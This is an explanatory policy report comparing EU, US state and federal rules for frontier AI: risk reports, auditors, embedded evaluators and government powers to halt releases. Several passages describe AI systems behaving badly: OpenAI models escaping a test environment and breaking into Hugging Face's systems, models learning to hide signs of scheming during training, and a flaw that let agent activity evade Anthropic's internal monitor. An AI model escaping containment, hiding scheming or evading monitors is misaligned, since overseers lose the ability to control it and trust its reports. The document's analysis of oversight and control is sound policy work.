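The Code partly addresses the conflict of interest this creates inside a company. A company meets the Code's rule on internal responsibilities if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring risk does not also run research or products.

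Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, and giving access only to vetted customers. They must withstand attempts to get around them. The developer must also protect the model's parameters from theft, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. At a minimum, it must plan for employees who turn against the company and for an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects, such as a foreign intelligence service, but it decides for itself which ones to expect.

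The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. They also stop applying when a developer publishes its own model's parameters, because there is nothing left to steal. The decision to publish is by far the most important safety decision for such a model, and the developer has to make it before knowing how people will modify the model.

### The Model Report

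The developer collects the results in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes every test result relevant to systemic risk, an explanation of how the testers obtained it, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show only its best results, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The report also covers the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

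The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. The report can arrive on launch day, which leaves the office no time to read it before the launch. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks. It need not include the test results, so the office could receive most of the evidence three weeks after the launch.

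Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. A developer can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't matter to the risk, and the developer must know of no other feature that makes it materially more dangerous. A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation or public summary. The earlier model may be one that went on sale before the Code was published in July 2025 and was never assessed under it, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This exception suits smaller versions of existing products, but it should rarely help a developer's most capable new model, which will usually score higher than earlier ones.

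The developer must update the report when something seriously weakens its case for accepting the risk, such as an incident or a new set of tools for the model. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is similarly safe or safer, or will have a more capable successor on the market within a month.

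Under the Code, a signatory's deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS, while California, like the Code, sets deadlines by severity.

### What the states require

A large developer's framework under California's SB 53 covers many of the same subjects. The developer must describe how it sets and tests its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, decides whether to release a model, protects parameters from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risk of using models internally. It must also review the framework at least once a year. New York and Illinois follow California closely. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that all of them include a safety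 framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk.

California makes a developer's framework binding but sets no minimum for its contents. The law does not specify how long tests must last, how skilled the testers must be or whether they must switch off the model's safeguards. A developer that writes a demanding framework therefore takes on heavier legal duties than one that writes a vague framework.

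When a large developer releases a model, it must add four things to the basic transparency report: summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to publish samples or explain what would change its mind. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the developer can include all this in a system card or model card, where AI companies already describe a new model and its tests. The law may therefore change little for a company that publishes long system cards. It has more effect on a company that would rather publish nothing, though that company could comply with a brief summary.

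The states go further than the Code on models that a company keeps for its own use. Signatories write a Model Report only for models they place on the market, although the Code calls for lighter tests and safeguards throughout development. Under the state laws, a large developer sends a state office confidential summaries that cover its internal models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that in California the developer can set its own reasonable schedule for these summaries.

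California's legislature considered making the internal assessments public, but amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The same amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. A signatory of the EU Code must also report patterns of near misses that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident.

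### What the public can see

Under SB 53, a developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law also exempts confidential reports to the state from California's Public Records Act, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, so a journalist cannot obtain them through an ordinary records request.

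The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may receive much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

| | **AI Office, under the Code** | **Public, under the Code** | **State laws** |
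|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Full text | Summary, where necessary | Public, with redactions |
| **Test results** | All relevant results, with random samples | General description, where necessary | Public summary |
| **Reasons for accepting the risk** | Detailed justification, with the conditions that would undermine it | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| **Internal use** | Part of the Model Report, for models on the market | No specific requirement | General approach is public; summaries of assessments are confidential |
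| **Serious incidents** | Reports within 2 to 15 days | No specific requirement | Confidential reports |

Outside researchers can compare what companies publish under the state laws, but only the AI Office can compare their Model Reports, which contain the evidence needed to judge whether a risk that one company rates "moderate" would be rated "high" at another.

### Following one risk to a release decision

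Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals attack hospitals. The developer might follow the Code's steps like this.

In one scenario, a small group with ordinary computing skills wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The group must find a weakness in the hospital's software, write a program to exploit it, enter the network and spread through it. The developer uses incident records and interviews with security experts to estimate that 20 such groups a year would fail on their own but try again with the model's help.

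**Capability test.** Testers switch off the safeguards, give the model the tools such a group would have, and run it 40 times against a replica of a hospital network. It completes the attack in 12 runs (30%). With only 40 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

**Threshold.** The developer's framework sets a tier at 20%. The model has reached it, so the developer can't release it without safeguards.

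**Safeguard.** The developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack, and it closes any account after five blocked requests.

**Test of the safeguard.** Testers write 500 disguised requests, and 15 of them, or 3%, get past the filter. If each attempt has the same independent chance, a criminal with one account and five attempts has this chance of getting at least one request through:

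1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14%

With ten accounts, the criminal has 50 attempts:

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

A real attacker would learn from failures and might do better, but an attack would probably take many successful requests, not just one.

**Remaining risk.** Real hospitals have staff who may notice an intruder, and the replica had none. The developer therefore halves the 30% success rate to 15%. The expected number of extra attacks each year is then:

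number of groups × chance of passing the filter × chance that the attack succeeds

Without the filter, the expected number of attacks is 20 × 1 × 0.15 = 3 a year. With the filter, it falls to 20 × 0.14 × 0.15 = 0.42 if each group has one account, but only to 20 × 0.78 × 0.15 ≈ 2.3 if each has ten. If an average attack costs €50 million, the expected annual damage is €150 million without the filter, €21 million with the filter and one account per group, and about €117 million with the filter and ten accounts per group.

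**Release decision.** Suppose the framework accepts less than one extra attack a year. If each group can open only one account, the developer may release the model. Even if the developer added a safety margin by starting from the top of the plausible range, 45% instead of 30%, the result would be only 0.63. If criminals can easily open ten accounts, the developer must first check customers' identities or restrict the model to organisations it has vetted. If the developer published the parameters, users could remove the filter, and the estimate would return to three attacks a year.

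The decision depends more on how easily a criminal can open a second account than on the model's abilities. The AI Office could find and question the developer's assumption about this in a full Model Report. A reader of a public summary might learn only that the developer tested its safeguards and considers the remaining risk moderate.

California's law would probably not require the developer to report this risk, because criminals direct the attack and the damage is far below the law's threshold for a single incident.

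Some developers restrict access to models with strong cyber abilities. CSIS reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. The Code lists limited access among its safeguards, and such a restriction is easier to undo than a general release.

### Should developers choose their own thresholds?

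In the hospital example, the developer set the tier at 20%. If it had chosen 50%, the same test would have triggered no safeguards, because even the top of the plausible range is below that. The developer could then have released the model without a filter and still followed its framework. A company about to launch an expensive product has an obvious reason to prefer the higher figure.

The main objection to the current state laws is that developers assess themselves. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that this leaves them "grading their own homework". The article proposes independent tests of the models themselves, much like crash tests for cars. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable.

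*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that disclosure alone doesn't reduce danger. It notes that several companies had already reported a greater risk that their models would enable biological threats, and that several had found people using their models for cyberattacks. These disclosures informed the public but didn't give anyone outside the companies the power to reduce the risks.

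Supporters of the laws reply with the phrase "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned that report in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument. It says that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the evidence to write better rules.

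Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these laws. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving. The report is also quite critical, calling for stronger outside evaluation and better information on incidents, and its contributors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

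The two sides therefore agree that someone other than the developer should check the evidence. They disagree more about who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and how soon. The Carnegie argument gives a good reason to let developers propose the first thresholds, since they know their models best. That reason weakens as governments collect several years of reports and learn which thresholds were too lenient.

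The argument also depends on developers disclosing enough evidence for their reasoning to be checked. Random samples and the conditions under which a developer would change its decision would help the AI Office do this. A short summary under state law could omit the assumption about accounts on which the hospital decision depended.

A government that set the threshold itself would also have to prescribe a common test, because a 20% success rate on one company's replica of a hospital may represent more danger than 40% on another's if the first replica is better defended. It would have to replace that test whenever models or hospital defences improved enough to make it misleading. The Code instead asks each developer to choose and justify its own measures, but the AI Office then has to compare results from tests that may have little in common.

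## Who checks the developer's assessment

In the example of the hospital attacks, the release decision depended on how many accounts a criminal could open. A developer that wants to launch soon has little reason to question its own assumption about that number. An outside reviewer might question it if the developer has to give one access to the assessment.

The table compares the rules in current law, the EU's Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws from September 2026 on the people who do the checking. In every row, the developer chooses its own checker, and the rules that address payment allow or require the developer to pay.

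| | **Who selects and pays** | **Access** | **What the public sees** | **After a bad finding** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53, New York RAISE Act** | Developer, if it uses anyone | Whatever the developer grants | A statement of how far outsiders took part | No set consequence |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Developer selects; no rule on payment | "Appropriate" access | A summary, where necessary | Developer must weigh it; the AI Office sees any available report |
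| **Illinois SB 315, from 2028** | Developer selects and pays | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general may seek a fine |
| **California SB 813** | Developer, if it wishes, from bodies the state designates | By agreement | The checker's yearly report on its own methods | No set consequence |
| **California AB 1405, from 2029** | Developer, from registered auditors | By agreement | No requirement; the report goes to the developer | No set consequence |
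| **FRONTIER Act: yearly audit** | Developer selects and pays | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general may sue over a breach of the framework |
| **FRONTIER Act: verification** | Developer hires a federally licensed body | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Developer must respond; urgent cases go to the Secretary of Commerce |

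### Disclosure and the EU's external evaluators

A developer in California or New York can lawfully report that no outside evaluator took part in its assessment. Leading companies invite outsiders to run some tests, but on terms the companies set. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes such work as a supplement to internal assessment "where appropriate", and the company decides when it is appropriate. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders still cannot reliably tell whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

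Developers also influence what evaluators publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received access from several companies to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies approved which confidential information the public report could include.

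A signatory of the EU's Code must normally appoint qualified independent evaluators alongside its own testers. The Code allows two exceptions (Samwald et al.). The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is for a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain in its Model Report why the exception applied.

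The second exception stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But a developer can help create the shortage by offering so little time or access that no competent evaluator wants the job. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often receive little time and limited access and information. It adds that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

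### Audits of compliance

The Illinois auditor will have much firmer rights. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Morrison Foerster explain that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the fee can't depend on the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

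The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act lets developers write their own frameworks, so the audit holds each company to its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also points out. In the hospital example, an auditor would check whether the company ran its test and applied its 20% threshold, but not whether 20% was low enough.

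Such an audit can still find serious failures, like a skipped test or a safeguard that the company announced but never built. It might also have caught World Bank staff failing to enforce their own rules on the Narmada dam. But a developer may release several models between yearly audits.

California requires no audit of frontier developers, but it has begun to regulate auditors. After 1 January 2029, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) will bar anyone not on a public register from selling audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list what they could not examine. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client in the previous 12 months. The state can remove auditors that break the rules from the register. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job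 with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit.

SB 813 creates a more select group, "independent verification organizations", which must have proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must set the criteria for designating them by 2028. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly makes hiring one optional. Developers might still hire one because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

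### Judging whether the safeguards are adequate

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers by their revenue and AI spending for the previous three years. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification body, which would go beyond compliance and judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

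Under the bill, safeguards are "good enough" if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, which is a demanding test for an auditor to apply. A model that brings in billions of dollars and speeds up medical research could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster, depending on how the verifier values the benefits and the risk. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

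The verifier would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see a bad report first and ask for changes. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan, which the department would also receive. Obstructing the process could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill leaves the question of when a developer must carry out a correction to later regulations. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

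On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a much looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it.

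### Why auditors who compete may grow lenient

A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a different one next year. An auditor that wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to go easy, even if its fee for this year is fixed. Leniency pays when

*q × V > d × L*

where *q* is how much an honest bad report raises the chance of losing the client, *V* is the future profit from that client, *d* is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor.

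Suppose a client is worth $4 million in future profit and a bad report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If lenient reports are discovered only 5% of the time, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than $24 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice. Conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois and California cover shareholdings, job offers and fees that depend on the result, but they barely affect *q* and *V*.

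Competition makes *q* larger, because an unhappy client has more auditors to choose from. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Frontier AI also has very few clients, so an auditor that lost one large developer might lose a fifth of its market.

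The FRONTIER Act would raise *L* by taking away a verifier's licence if a model it had approved had inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without some protection, few organisations could take on the risk of judging these models, but immunity this broad removes one of their main reasons to be careful.

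### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The scheme limited how many factories an auditor could take on, and auditors who misreported could be disqualified.

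*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They picked 233 factories at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They randomly assigned auditors to the 233 factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

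Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Firms that audited factories in both groups reported more truthfully when the factory had not chosen them. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones could not explain this result, so the old system's problem was mostly its incentives.

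Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central pool. In the formula above, random assignment brings *q* close to zero, and repeat measurements raise *d*. The FRONTIER Act has a version of repeat measurement, since the Commerce Department could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. No arrangement in the table has random assignment. A government could add it fairly easily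 by letting an agency assign auditors from an approved list and charging developers a levy to pay them.

Repeat checks would be harder to interpret for AI than for factories. Technicians in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, so a large gap between two readings was strong evidence of a false report. With AI, two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. The Gujarat design would fit compliance audits best, because a second auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

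### Evaluators inside the company

Even an honest auditor can miss a great deal from outside the company. Most external evaluators have tested a model by sending it requests over the internet, so they learn little about how the company itself uses and supervises the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees have to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

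In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluator found that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also failed to monitor some agents that other agents had started.

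The second case followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

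Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedding evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. GovAI's paper, published on 21 September 2026, describes only two embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, both from before these promises. Both were short and narrow, and neither was the continuing arrangement that Amodei promised.

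The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle.

| **Question** | **Main options** | **Recommendation** |
|---|---|---|
| **What to examine** | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three at a minimum, and more later |
| **How to gather information** | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
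| **How long to stay** | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| **When to assess** | At the developer's choice, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| **On what terms** | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| **What to publish** | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
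| **Whom to alert** | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or a government | A senior employee, then the board; in time, a government body for grave unresolved problems |

Continuous access matters because some warning signs disappear before release. A model can show signs of scheming during training and then learn to hide them, so a test of the finished model finds nothing. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators who see only the finished model can't track such a change.

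None of the seven questions covers who chooses the evaluator, although independence comes under the terms. A developer that selects its embedded evaluators and can decline to reappoint them has the same influence over them as a factory in Gujarat had over its auditor. That influence may be even stronger, since evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months could come to share their outlook.

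### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

An embedded team of evaluators would cost a large developer little relative to its revenue. Suppose a team of ten costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold, and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Staff time spent helping the evaluators adds to this, but an accident can cost far more. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

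Cost is a more serious objection for small auditors. California's agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000, which could drive out the small nonprofits that do some of the best work.

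Secrecy is a reasonable concern because evaluators inside a company may overhear plans or learn engineering methods that a rival would value. But working on site can also make secrets safer, since the developer doesn't have to send passwords or provide model access over the internet. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned computers, escorts, and a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. Other industries already have such rules. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

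Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. The paper mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would then see mainly the assessments that went well. The paper recommends a better arrangement, in which the developer may remove sensitive details but the evaluator controls the text and says whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could also challenge a redaction, and the Commerce Department could read the original to decide whether the developer had removed too much.

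The hardest objection to answer is that few organisations can do this work, and each evaluator who moves into a developer's office has less time to test new models before release. The usual reply is that steady demand will lead more people to train for the work, which is plausible over several years but does little for the Illinois audits, which begin in January 2028. The shortage also makes the lesson from Gujarat harder to apply, because an agency can't assign auditors at random if only one team knows how to test for a particular danger. However, a developer can't easily threaten to replace that team either.

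Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification duty would begin one year after the department licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on a client. This would avoid forcing companies to hire unqualified verifiers, but if no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin.

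## Government review before release and the power to stop it

A government can have three separate powers over a model's release: to see the model before the public does, to demand changes to it, and to forbid or halt its release. People often call all three "review" or "licensing", although a testing agency with early access may find a serious danger and have no authority to act on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier could warn of an imminent catastrophe, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model.

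| | **See the model before release** | **Demand changes** | **Forbid or halt release** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal government** | If the developer agrees | By negotiation | No statute written for AI models; it used export controls once, on disputed legal grounds |
| **European Commission** | Can require information and access, but does not routinely review models before release | Yes | Yes, but releases need no prior approval |
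| **California** | No; it receives documents | No; it can sue for a fine | No |
| **China** | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes | Yes |
| **United Kingdom** | If the developer agrees | No | No |

### Voluntary access in the United States

The main federal testing agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It first signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The two earlier agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI can't restrict a model, whatever it finds. By October the agency had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation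 and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring. The order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyberattack and defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

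The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

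The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The EU's Code of Practice and the state laws would still require its developer to consider that danger.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a scheme without a statute authorising it, and the order invokes none. The Congressional Research Service says that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

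The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, an official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). It briefed selected companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish the document, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

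Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The order against Anthropic's models

Ten days after the executive order, the government used separate export-control powers to take two Anthropic models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

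Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in any detail.

The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that the export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and that users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days. The government had allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after 14 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the shutdown at two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* puts it at roughly three.

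Accounts of the legal basis also differ. Soon after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) inferred from press reports that Lutnick had probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and pointed to a power under it concerning weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is the better guide because it describes the letter itself. It says the letter cited both a section of the Act on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

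Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its parameters or source code. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give the department power over such remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. And the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national worldwide.

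An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew it on 30 June, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and a future secretary could try the same method again.

### What the government knew and what it got

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, it found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the code.

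Officials described a much more serious failure and blamed it on the company's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

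The public evidence favours Anthropic, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, and the government has published none of its own.

The government used the order to obtain changes. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers can't tell whether the same terms would satisfy the government.

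OpenAI soon faced a similar demand. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners rather than to everyone, as it had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

A rough calculation shows why a company might agree to wait for clearance. The release of GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for clearance, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. If a day of delay costs as much as a day of shutdown, waiting is cheaper only when the chance of a shutdown order is above 12/19, or 63%. That threshold falls to 32% if a shutdown costs twice as much per day, because customers already depend on the model, and to 13% if it costs five times as much. The threat of a shutdown can therefore persuade a company to wait even when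 it thinks it would probably win in court.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues from the left that these events amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the right. Both are correct about the effect on OpenAI, but a licensing law would specify what a company must prove, and no public document does that for American developers.

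September's White House Accord left this arrangement in place and gave the government no new power over releases. In December its signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had the legal power to restrict frontier models since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

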